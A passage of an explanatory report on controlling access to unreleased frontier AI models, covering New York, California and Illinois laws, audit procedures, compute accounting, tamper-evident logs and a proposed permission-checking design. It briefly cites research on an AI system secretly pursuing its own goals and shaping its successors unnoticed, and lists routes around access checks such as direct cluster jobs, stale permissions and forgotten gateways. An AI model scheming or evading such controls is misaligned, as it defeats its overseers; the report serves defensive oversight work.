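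New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the original text with one close to California's. Frameworks must still cover subjects including unreleased weights and internal use, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with details of the company, its owners and its contacts, but they don't have to describe its models.

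New York dropped the wording in its RAISE Act that would have mattered most for access. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version in which "unauthorized use" of a model could be a safety incident if it suggested that the model could cause critical harm. A laboratory might have had to report a case like the Mythos one under that version, but probably would not under the replacement, which uses California's definition.

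Illinois, which passed SB 315 in 2026, is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the details, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment.

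The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

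The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. If the framework contains no commitment about who may call Heron, the auditor may have little to test that access against. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

| Text | Discovery | Routing | Compute |
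|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Signatories report on models to the AI Office, normally by launch | Authorisation for access to weights, perhaps including prompts | Limits on output, to prevent theft |
| California and New York | Developers send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Only what the developer's framework promises | No limit on use |
| Illinois | The same summaries, and an auditor sees unredacted documents | The same, but an auditor checks the promise | No limit on use |

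### Employees who report outside the company

California protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovers that 40 contractors can call Heron without approval might not qualify, because her job may have nothing to do with such risks. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of people employees may report to also leaves out journalists, whom the employees in Axios' November 2026 report spoke to.

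California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Under SB 53, directors do not receive complaints that accuse them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless presents Illinois' channel, which has the same updates and summaries, as an advance on California. According to the same source, New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

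### The case for telling outsiders

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments need to know about models in internal use. The companies that build the most advanced systems have them first and can use them to speed up their own research. A company that gets ahead this way may extend its lead, and then has less reason to release its best models. If so, the models the public can use become a poor guide to what AI can do.

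The paper concentrates on two dangers. A system that secretly pursues its own goals might help to build its successors before anyone notices, and a company might gain enough power from its internal systems to threaten democratic institutions that don't know the systems exist. Because both would harm people outside the company, the paper argues that the company shouldn't make decisions about internal use alone. It recommends giving selected staff and government agencies a description of a system's capabilities, tests and safeguards before internal use begins. As precedents, it cites the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which can restrict use inside an organisation.

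The paper acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies use models internally, so in 2025 its argument rested mostly on incentives and forecasts. The Hugging Face attack has since strengthened part of that argument, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. A better-informed regulator might still not have prevented the attack, since an official could have read an accurate description of the model and missed the weakness in its test environment.

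Stix and colleagues also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts, and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover more than public or commercial release. The three state laws largely rule out that broader reading by defining deployment as making a model available to a third party. They cover internal use through the confidential summaries.

Laboratories have good reasons to limit what they disclose, since a leak like that of Anthropic's draft announcements can help both competitors and thieves. California law lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must explain any redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

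These arguments are strong against publishing everything, but much weaker against telling five officials. The risk grows as more people learn the information, and New York's office may share the summaries with other government bodies at its discretion. An agency that receives the summaries should keep its own list of who has read each one.

### Telling a regulator about Heron

A regulator can learn about a model without being able to use it. Suppose Heron's laboratory sends a state office a two-page entry containing a reference number, the date internal use began, the main safety test results and the model's known dangers. It also gives the number of people who hold each permission and the compute used that quarter. The entry contains no key, network address or internal model name, so anyone who stole it could not use it to call Heron. The office can ask questions about the model by citing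 the reference number.

Officials who can't call the model have to trust the laboratory's description of it, but outside evaluators can check that description. Under the EU Code, evaluators should receive suitable access to the model and an adequate compute budget, and signatories send the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. An evaluator therefore needs permission to know of the model, call it and spend compute on it for a few weeks, while the official who reads the findings needs only permission to know of it.

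The Code also forbids laboratories from storing or analysing evaluators' prompts and answers without the evaluators' express permission. The audit log can still record the calls themselves.

An auditor checking access needs to see the records and make test calls that the system should refuse. She usually doesn't need Heron's answers.

### An audit in five steps

The Illinois law requires audits to follow generally accepted standards but does not specify any tests for access. The following procedure is one way to test access, using invented numbers.

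The auditor starts by listing every model, checking the catalogue against other records. These include scheduler records, the router's settings and the secure registry that the EU Code calls for, which covers every device and location that stores a model's weights. If the catalogue contains 40 models and the storage systems hold weights for 46, she asks about the other six. Four may be old training versions, one may be a copy of Heron that a researcher fine-tuned and renamed, and one may be a model that its team never registered.

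She then lists who holds each permission for each model, expanding every group, alias and service account into individual people and programs. The "Evaluation team" group may contain 80 people, 12 of them at a vendor. If the laboratory uses attribute rules, she runs them against every account. She must also include people who can bypass the usual checks, such as cluster administrators who can load a saved copy of Heron directly.

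Next she takes a random sample of grants and checks whether the right person approved each one, what it was approved for and when it expires. If 30 of 600 grants are faulty, a sample of 60 has only about a 4% chance of missing them all. But if only one is faulty, the sample has a 90% chance of missing it. She should therefore check every grant for the most dangerous models and sample the rest.

To check revocations, the auditor starts with payroll records or the vendor's list of departures rather than the access system, which may not show that somebody has left. For each person in the sample, she compares when they left with when their last permission ended and when they made their last successful call.

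In the fourth step, the auditor tries forbidden calls from accounts that should have no access, using harmless prompts in case one gets through. She tries Heron's exact name, an alias, the server's direct address, an expired key, the vendor environment and a job on the cluster. She also makes a few calls from an account that should have access, so that she doesn't mistake a faulty test for a working defence.

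These calls also test the log, because the auditor knows what she sent. If all 60 of her forbidden attempts are refused but the log contains only 57 refusals, the laboratory is failing to record some refusals.

Finally, she checks the laboratory's records against one another. Every successful call in the gateway's log should have a grant valid at that moment, and every job in the scheduler's records should have an approval. The compute used should roughly equal what these calls and jobs needed.

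The restrictions that Illinois allows could make this last step difficult, because nobody can match a million log entries by reading them on a screen without taking notes. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to write the search, watch it run on the laboratory's machines and take away only the totals and the exceptions. She should choose the dates and accounts herself, since laboratory staff could otherwise select a sample with no faults.

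### Accounting for Heron's processor-hours

Suppose the machines that had Heron loaded ran for 100,000 processor-hours last month. The gateway logged 1.2 million requests from callers with valid permission, averaging 90 processor-seconds each, for a total of 30,000 hours. Approved evaluation and training jobs used 60,000 hours, and idle machines kept ready for requests used another 6,000.

| Heron's use in one month | Processor-hours | Possible error |
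|---|---|---|
| Metered in total | 100,000 | 500 |
| Authorised requests | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| Approved jobs | 60,000 | 600 |
| Idle time | 6,000 | 600 |
| Left to investigate | 4,000 | 3,200 |

The gap doesn't prove misuse, because every figure is uncertain. If all the errors point the same way, they explain 3,200 of the 4,000 hours and leave 800 unexplained. If the errors are independent, they will probably cancel out in part, leaving a combined error of about 1,800 hours (the square root of the sum of their squares). In both cases the auditor should look further, because the errors don't account for the whole gap.

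Suppose the auditor finds that 2,500 hours came from one job, which used 50 processors for 50 hours. A researcher whose permission had expired had started it directly on the cluster from a saved copy of Heron. Another 900 hours came from a program that retried failed requests, each of which the gateway had logged only once. The remaining 600 hours are well within the margin of error, so the auditor can reasonably stop there.

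Requests are the hardest part to measure. One processor often works on several at once, so the time assigned to each is an estimate, and a long answer takes more work than a short one. The laboratory can improve the estimate by sending 10,000 typical requests to an isolated copy of Heron. At 90 seconds each, they should use 250 processor-hours. If they use 230, the 90-second estimate was too high, and unauthorised use may have gone unnoticed. Records can also disagree because of timing, since a job that runs past midnight on the last day of the month may appear in one record for that month and in another for the next.

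The auditor should also compare the records for each machine and each day. If she checks only the monthly total, an overestimate of authorised use on Monday can hide unauthorised use on Saturday. If the hours attributed to authorised work exceed the hours metered, some machines are probably not being metered.

This method finds large jobs much better than small ones. A group that sent Heron 200 requests a day would use 150 processor-hours in a month, which an error of 1,800 could easily hide. If those requests went through the gateway, the auditor would find them by comparing each caller with the list of permissions. If they bypassed it, she would have to rely on the forbidden calls to find the route.

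### Who should keep the log

All of these checks depend on accurate records, so people should not be able to edit a log that records their actions. Even someone who broke a rule by accident may be tempted to alter it. The people who keep the log should have no access to the models it covers and should not report to the managers of those projects. The EU Code suggests a similar separation for executives, in which the person who supports and monitors risk management is not also responsible for research or products.

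The people who keep the access log need supervision too, because they can see which models exist and who uses them. A different group, such as the internal auditors, should hold the record of who has searched or changed the log. Programs and AI agents that write to the log should be able to add entries but not alter or delete them.

A laboratory can also make changes to its access log easy to detect. The logging system computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. A person with full control of the system could recompute them all, so the laboratory sends the latest hash to its outside auditor every day. The hash doesn't reveal what the log contains, but the auditor can later check that the entries still produce it.

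Hashes can't detect a call that the system never logged, or one that someone deleted before the day's hash went out. The test calls and compute records help find these, provided that different people control the log and the processor meter, because an administrator who runs both can make the records match.

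## A design with one decision point and three permissions

Commercial gateways for AI models already separate some of the checks on discovery, routing and compute. They were not built to keep a model secret, because their customers mostly use released models, but their documentation gives a good idea of how separate checks work and where they leave gaps.

### How existing gateways split the checks

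LLM Gateway's *Org Models Directory* describes a service that connects customers to models from many providers. When a program requests the list of models with its key, it gets only those allowed by the rules for its organisation, team, member and key. The list ignores remaining credits and budgets, so a customer who has run out of money can still see a model but can't use it. This seems the right choice, because a list that depended on the balance would change during the day, and customers couldn't tell whether a model was missing because they lacked permission or money.

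The service's dashboard also shows the models that a customer's compliance policy blocks, greyed out and with the reasons. This helps staff who want to request an exception, and it is harmless for released models. But a grey entry for Heron, the invented unreleased model, would reveal its name to the whole company. Programs can retrieve LLM Gateway's full public catalogue, which includes models they may not call but leaves out customers' private models. A laboratory could copy that rule by letting anyone list all released models but no unreleased ones.

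Databricks, a data and AI company, requires separate privileges for reaching a model and running it. A caller needs USE CATALOG and USE SCHEMA to reach the two containers that hold a connection to a model provider, and EXECUTE to send a request (*Discover and govern access to external model providers (model provider services)*). An object's owner can't open it to everyone, because somebody else controls the containers.

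Another privilege, BROWSE, lets people see an object's name and description and request access to it, but not use it. Microsoft, which offers Databricks on its cloud, repeats the recommendation to grant BROWSE to all users. That is good advice for a company's sales data, but it would show every user Heron's name and description. Administrators grant BROWSE on a whole catalogue, so a laboratory would need a separate catalogue for each secret project. Some software only needs to read information about models. Atlan's *Permissions for Databricks AI models* asks customers to give its cataloguing tool this access, and explains that the tool doesn't need EXECUTE.

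LangChain says that when its developer platform, LangSmith, blocks a request for a model, the error message includes the name of the policy responsible. The developer then knows which rule to ask about, but a policy name like "Heron evaluators only" would reveal the unreleased model. A laboratory could avoid this by giving its policies reference numbers instead. LangSmith also has a separate error code for a spent budget, so callers can tell whether the model is forbidden or the budget has run out. LLM Gateway uses the same code for a spent limit as for an expired or disabled key, which makes faults harder to diagnose.

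The products also differ in when they count spending. LangSmith records a request's cost after the request finishes, so several requests sent close together can all pass. LangChain warns that the total may then exceed the cap. Hadrian, another gateway, reserves an estimated cost before each request and corrects it afterwards.

Their defaults matter more for an unreleased model. LangSmith allows every model if no policy applies, and LLM Gateway lets a key without rules use everything. DataRobot's *LLM gateway permissions and evaluation* describes a gateway that denies access if nobody has written a rule. Allowing everything by default saves work when all the models are public, but it would open Heron to everyone from the moment an engineer added it until somebody restricted it.

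Products also differ in how they combine rules. In LangSmith, an access policy for one API key replaces the organisation's policy, so it can allow a model that the organisation's policy leaves out. In LLM Gateway, rules for a team, a member and a key can each only narrow what the level above allows. LLM Gateway's approach is safer for secret models, but people must make every exception at the top level.

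### Eight combinations of three permissions

The permissions to know about Heron, call it and spend compute on it don't form a strict sequence, so there are eight possible combinations. A single number from 0 to 3 could describe each person's access if people had to know about Heron before they could call it, and be able to call it before they could spend compute on it.

| Discovery | Routing | Compute | Plausible holder |
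|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | An ordinary customer |
| Yes | No | No | An auditor or a finance analyst |
| Yes | Yes | No | An engineer who has reached her spending cap |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A member of the Heron team |
| No | Yes | Yes | A blind tester |
| No | No | Yes | A cluster operator who assigns processors to numbered jobs |
| Yes | No | Yes | An operations engineer who starts copies of Heron but may not send it prompts |
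| No | Yes | No | Nobody for long |

The ladder accounts for only the top four rows. A laboratory that used it would have to tell its blind testers about Heron and let its operations engineers send prompts.

The engineer who has reached her cap can still make some requests. Anthropic sells companies a gateway for Claude Code that refuses further prompts from a developer who has reached the limit, but still counts the tokens in a prompt because, Anthropic explains, counting is free. The last row applies only temporarily, as when a blind tester has used up the day's allowance and is waiting for it to reset.

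Giving Heron's jobs numbers such as "7731" hides the model's name and who works on it, but perhaps not much else. An experienced cluster operator who sees how much memory a job needs may well guess that it is for the next large model.

Databricks already supports something close to the blind tester's row. Customers can set up a model service, a named route to one or more models. According to Databricks' *Discover and govern access to model services*, the system checks whether the service's *owner* may use those models, while the caller needs permission only for the service. A tester could call "sample-b" without any access to Heron. This design deliberately lets owners pass on their own access, which is usually treated as a flaw called the confused deputy problem. If the owner loses access, the service stops working for everybody. For an unreleased model, it would be better to check the tester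 too, under a rule that allows routing without discovery.

### The record and the grant

The design proposed here gives each model one record, which a single decision point checks for all three permissions. No laboratory has published a system like it. Heron's record contains a permanent reference number, the model's versions, the model it was derived from and a list of rules. Each rule specifies who holds which permissions, for what purpose, up to what limit and until when. The examples below use three rules.

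| Holder | Discovery | Routing | Compute | Purpose | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | Yes | Yes | $50 a day | Development | In 90 days |
| A contractor | No | Yes | $10 a day | Blind test | Friday, 6 pm |
| agent-381 | Yes | Yes | $30 in total | Development | Today, 6 pm |

If someone fine-tunes Heron, the new model gets its own record with no permission holders. An approver can copy Heron's rules to that record if the change is routine. The storage system won't save new weights without a record, which keeps unregistered copies from piling up.

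Four systems enforce the rules:

1. The catalogue asks which models the caller may discover and lists only those, along with any aliases open to the caller.
2. The gateway establishes who is calling and looks for the requested name on that same list. If the name isn't there, the caller gets the same "not found" error as for an invented name.
3. The router chooses the exact version, then asks the decision point whether this caller may be routed to it and may spend the estimated cost.
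4. The scheduler assigns processors only to work that comes with a valid grant.

A *grant* is the decision point's answer to the router. It is a short document that lists the principal, the exact model version, the purpose, the maximum cost of the work and an expiry time, normally 60 seconds away. The decision point signs it with a secret key. The scheduler holds the matching public key, so it can check that nobody has altered the grant, without having to contact the decision point again. The laboratory sends grants only between its own services, because a blind tester who saw one could read the model's name.

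Jobs that start directly on the cluster bypass the gateway and the router, so the scheduler itself requests a grant for compute permission only.

The gateway should also reject any request it can't interpret. LangSmith does this under its stricter setting, for example when a request names its model twice. If such a request were accepted, the gateway might check one name while the router acted on the other.

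In pseudocode, the rule has two parts. The catalogue and the gateway use "may", and the router and the scheduler use "issue_grant".

```
may(who, act, model, purpose):
    if model has no record:
        return NO
    if who is an agent and may(parent of who, act, model, purpose) is NO:
        return NO
    if a current rule gives who this act on model for this purpose:
        return YES
    return NO

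issue_grant(who, acts, version, purpose, amount):
    for each act in acts:
        if may(who, act, model of version, purpose) is NO:
            refuse
    if amount exceeds what who, or any parent of who, has left:
        refuse
    reserve amount from who and from every parent
    return signed(who, version, purpose, amount, expiry)
```

The decision point refuses any request that doesn't reach a matching rule. It must check the remaining money and reserve it in one step.

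### An employee, a contractor and an agent

The engineer opens her coding tool and finds Heron in the menu. She sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which costs 5 cents at the invented prices used earlier. Her tool limits the answer to 2,000 tokens, which caps its cost at another 5 cents. The router chooses version heron-0412 and requests a grant for 10 cents. She has spent $14.80 of her $50 today, so the decision point reserves the money and signs the grant. The answer is only 1,000 tokens long, so the request costs 7.5 cents and the other 2.5 cents go back to her allowance.

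The contractor's menu lists only "sample-b". When he sends it a prompt, the router again selects heron-0412. His rule allows routing and compute for a blind test, so he gets an answer labelled "sample-b", and the log records both names. Later he hears a rumour and types "heron". The gateway returns "not found" because that name isn't on his list.

Suppose he then learns the router's internal address and uses it to request Ibis, the laboratory's other unreleased model. The router requests a grant, but the decision point finds no rule for him on Ibis's record and refuses the request. The same check would probably have stopped the contractor in the Claude Mythos Preview case, unless somebody had added a rule for all evaluators to the new model's record.

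The engineer's agent, agent-381, is testing Heron on 500 coding problems at 7.5 cents each. After 399 problems, it has spent $29.925 of its $30. The next request needs a 10-cent reservation, which is more than the agent has left, so it saves its results and asks the engineer for more. Its spending also counts against her own limit. She has $5.20 left today, and the other 101 problems would cost about $7.58. She can raise the agent's limit enough to cover some of them, or ask her manager to raise hers.

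If agent-381 asks for Ibis, the decision point refuses, even though the engineer may use Ibis herself, because both of them need a rule and Ibis's record has none for the agent. Databricks describes a weaker arrangement for agents' tools, in which the agent runs with exactly the permissions of the person who made the request. More specific rules are already practical. LangChain's *Create a gateway policy* explains how customers can write a policy for a single agent, and Anthropic offers a spending ceiling for a single agent session.

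### When the decision point fails

Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 shows the risk of making access decisions centrally. The system that failed, Service Control, handles authorization, policy and quotas for all requests to Google Cloud's APIs, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes. In Google's account, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy change with blank fields entered the system at about 10:45 am Pacific time. Because quotas apply worldwide, the system copied the change to every region within seconds. Recently added code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region. According to GitLab's *Incident Review*, the outage began affecting GitLab's service five minutes after the policy change, and the effects lasted 2 hours and 56 minutes.

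Google had introduced the new code one region at a time, but this did not expose the fault, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout. A laboratory should therefore introduce policy changes gradually as well, for example by applying a new rule in one data centre ten minutes before the others.

Revocations can't wait ten minutes. They could use a separate message that contains only a rule's number and the instruction to end that rule, so less can go wrong.

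The laboratory must also decide what happens to requests during an outage. When the spending database for Anthropic's gateway doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through by default, so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. Customers who want no unmetered spending can set it to refuse instead. The default seems sensible for released models, but the gateway should refuse requests for Heron. If 40 people work with Heron and the decision point is down for three hours, the laboratory loses at most 120 hours of work, and most of those people can do something else in the meantime.

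Training runs need different treatment. Stopping 10,000 processors at $2 an hour each wastes $20,000 for every hour of the outage, and any unsaved work is lost. The scheduler should stop a job at once if the decision point refuses to renew its grant, but let an approved job continue for a few hours if it can't reach the decision point. The extra time needs a limit because an attacker could cut the connection to keep a revoked job running.

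A compromise of the decision point is worse than an outage, because an intruder who controls it can sign grants for any model. The earlier flaw in the LiteLLM gateway suggests that such an attack is plausible. The laboratory can keep the signing key in separate hardware, require two people to change the decision point's software, and give the scheduler its own ceiling on each model's total use. A firewall with different administrators can limit what agents reach. These measures limit the damage, but they don't remove the objection to a single decision point, since with separate systems an intruder who took over the gateway would still need to get past the scheduler.

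### Delay and scale

The best public measurements of a large central decision service come from Google's Zanzibar, which checks permissions for products including Drive, Photos and YouTube. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that it stores trillions of access rules and handles millions of checks per second.

During one week in December 2018, a typical check took about 3 milliseconds. At the busiest times, 95% finished within roughly 11 milliseconds and 99.9% within 93. Pang and colleagues measured these times at the servers, so the figures exclude network travel time. If Heron takes five seconds to answer a prompt, two checks of 11 milliseconds each would add less than half a percent. They would add 22% for a small model that answers in a tenth of a second, so a laboratory might reasonably use a lighter check for its released models.

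A laboratory would need far less capacity than Zanzibar. If 100,000 agents each called a model once a second and each call needed one check, the decision point would receive 100,000 checks a second, compared with Zanzibar's peak that week of about 4.2 million. Google ran Zanzibar on more than 10,000 servers in several dozen clusters, so "one decision point" can mean a single service running on thousands of machines.

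Quotas are harder, and Zanzibar is a poor precedent for them because it stores permissions, which seldom change, while a remaining allowance changes with every request. Zanzibar's writes peaked at about 25,000 a second, and the median write took 127 milliseconds because servers in several places had to agree on it. If each of the 100,000 agents reserved money for each request, they would produce four times Zanzibar's peak write rate.

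One solution is to let a grant cover all of an agent's requests to one version for a minute. The scheduler counts them down locally, so the decision point handles only about 1,700 reservations a second. But reserving a minute's worth of requests at 10 cents each sets aside $6 per agent, even if the agent sends only three. Agents with little money left would need smaller reservations.

Pang and colleagues also report that Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which is equivalent to less than two minutes of complete downtime per quarter. They counted a check as successful if it finished within 5 seconds, or 15 seconds if it needed very recent data, and they excluded clients that exceeded their quotas. The record is still impressive, but Google has much more experience running such systems than an AI laboratory does, so a laboratory should expect longer outages.

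### Permissions that outlast their revocation

Fast central services keep copies of their permissions in many places, and a copy can be out of date. Databricks warns that a change may take a few minutes to reach every request, and that old privileges may work in the meantime. With Anthropic's gateway, a developer removed from the company's login system may keep access until the current session expires. Sessions last one hour by default.

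A short delay can still do harm if something changes during it. Suppose a manager ends a contractor's access to Heron at noon. At 12:01, the team adds heron-0413, a version that is much better at designing pathogens, and applies Heron's rules to it. At 12:02, the contractor sends heron-0413 a request through a data centre whose copy of the rules dates from 11:59. That copy still gives him access to Heron, so the check passes and he can use a model that was added after his access ended.

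Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Zanzibar prevents it with a token that records a time. When somebody changes a document, the application gets a token and stores it with the new content. Every later check for that content includes the token, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least as recent as the token. In the example, heron-0413 would carry a token from 12:01. The data centre couldn't use its rules from 11:59 and would have to fetch newer ones, including the contractor's removal.

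This protection slows some checks. When Zanzibar had to use data less than ten seconds old, the slowest 5% of checks took 60 milliseconds or more, compared with about 10 for ordinary checks. Most checks don't need such recent data, but the laboratory could require it every time for a model as dangerous as heron-0413, because 60 milliseconds is trivial to someone waiting several seconds for an answer.

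Tokens don't end grants that the decision point has already signed. If grants last 60 seconds, the contractor could start no requests after 12:01, and the scheduler could cut off any answer still in progress. A long job would renew its grant every ten minutes, so a job whose owner lost access at noon would stop by 12:10. A week-long job would need 1,008 renewals, a negligible load for a service that handles thousands of requests a second.

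### Administrators and paths around the gateway

People who manage access rules can usually give themselves access. In Databricks, the MANAGE privilege on an object doesn't include the right to use it, but Microsoft notes that people with MANAGE can grant themselves that right. Requiring two people to approve every new rule on an unreleased model would make this harder.

The laboratory should also make it impossible to change a rule without recording the change. Anthropic's gateway does this for spending caps by saving the old and new values to an audit record in the same database operation as the change, so either both are saved or neither is.

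A harder objection is that the decision point holds a complete list of secret models and everyone who works on them. The laboratory's catalogue, gateway and cluster already hold most of this information, but each has only part of it. The decision point needs only reference numbers, so the catalogue can keep the names and descriptions, encrypted separately for each project. An administrator would then see that 12 people have access to model 88213, but if all 12 belong to the biology team, the administrator can still guess what the model is for. The laboratory has to trust some people with this information, and the best it can do is keep that group small and monitor what they do.

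Central rules also have no effect on a path that doesn't check them. Databricks customers can attach a policy to a model provider, for example to block unsafe answers. That policy doesn't run when a caller reaches the provider through a model service, so administrators must attach it to the service too. Databricks' *Migration Guide* describes another gap. After a customer moves to the new gateway, the old gateway's addresses keep working until an administrator switches them off.

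New kinds of request can also open gaps. LLM Gateway lists more than a dozen kinds that its checks cover, including chat, images, speech and video. Its moderation service ignores rules about models so that it stays compatible with existing programs. That exception is deliberate and probably harmless, but a laboratory with as many kinds of request could easily forget to check one.

Requiring a grant at the scheduler and at the model's own server closes most of these paths. Someone who finds the server's address, or an old gateway that nobody switched off, still can't call the model without a signed grant. An audit can test this by attempting the forbidden calls. The grant requirement doesn't stop people who can copy Heron's weights to a machine that doesn't check grants. The laboratory could encrypt the weights and release the key only to servers that check grants, but the researchers who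 develop Heron may need to read the weights directly, in which case the design would do very little to restrict them.

### Compared with a single grant or separate systems

The main alternatives are a single grant that carries all three permissions and separate systems that each keep their own list.

| | Single grant | Separate systems | One decision point, three permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations it can express | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
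| Changes needed to remove a person | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| What one mistaken approval opens | Everything | One permission | Usually one permission |
| What fails in an outage | All access | One kind of check | All access to unreleased models |
| Where an auditor finds the rules | One list | Three lists to reconcile | One record per model |

A single grant works for a small team whose members do similar work, but not for a laboratory with blind testers, auditors and agents.

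Pang and colleagues argue against separate permission systems for each application. A shared system gives every application the same rules, helps applications work together, and lets engineers solve the difficult problems once. It also supports common tools, such as a search engine that respects permissions. At a laboratory, such a search engine could leave Heron's test reports out of the results for anyone without discovery permission. These are the judgements of engineers who built a shared system, but the paper doesn't compare Zanzibar with the separate systems it replaced, and its figures don't establish that centralising permissions prevents leaks.

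Zanzibar also lets applications define their own rules, and it holds more than 1,500 sets of rules from hundreds of applications. The Heron team could likewise write its own rules within limits set by the laboratory, and the decision point would store and apply them.

Separate systems have one advantage, because each can compensate for mistakes in the others. Suppose 200 people with access to Heron leave in a year, and staff miss 2% of the removals they should make. With one record, four people keep all their permissions. With three independent lists, a former employee can still use Heron only if staff miss both the routing and the compute removals. The chance of this is 0.04% per departure, or about one person every 12 years.

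The advantage depends on the mistakes being independent, and they often won't be. If nobody tells the security team that someone has left, that person stays on all three lists. Separate lists also take three times as much work to maintain, so staff may miss more removals. Linking the central record to the payroll would catch most of the four cases on the day people leave, and rules that expire after 90 days would end the rest.

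Under any arrangement, wrongly refused access is easier to find than wrongly granted access, because an engineer who can't reach Heron complains within the hour, while nobody complains about having access they shouldn't have. A laboratory that adopts the design could therefore first run it beside its existing checks without letting it block anything. If the two disagree about 50 of a day's 100,000 requests, staff can look into all 50. Some disagreements will come from rules that somebody forgot to enter, and others may come from people who were never supposed to have access.
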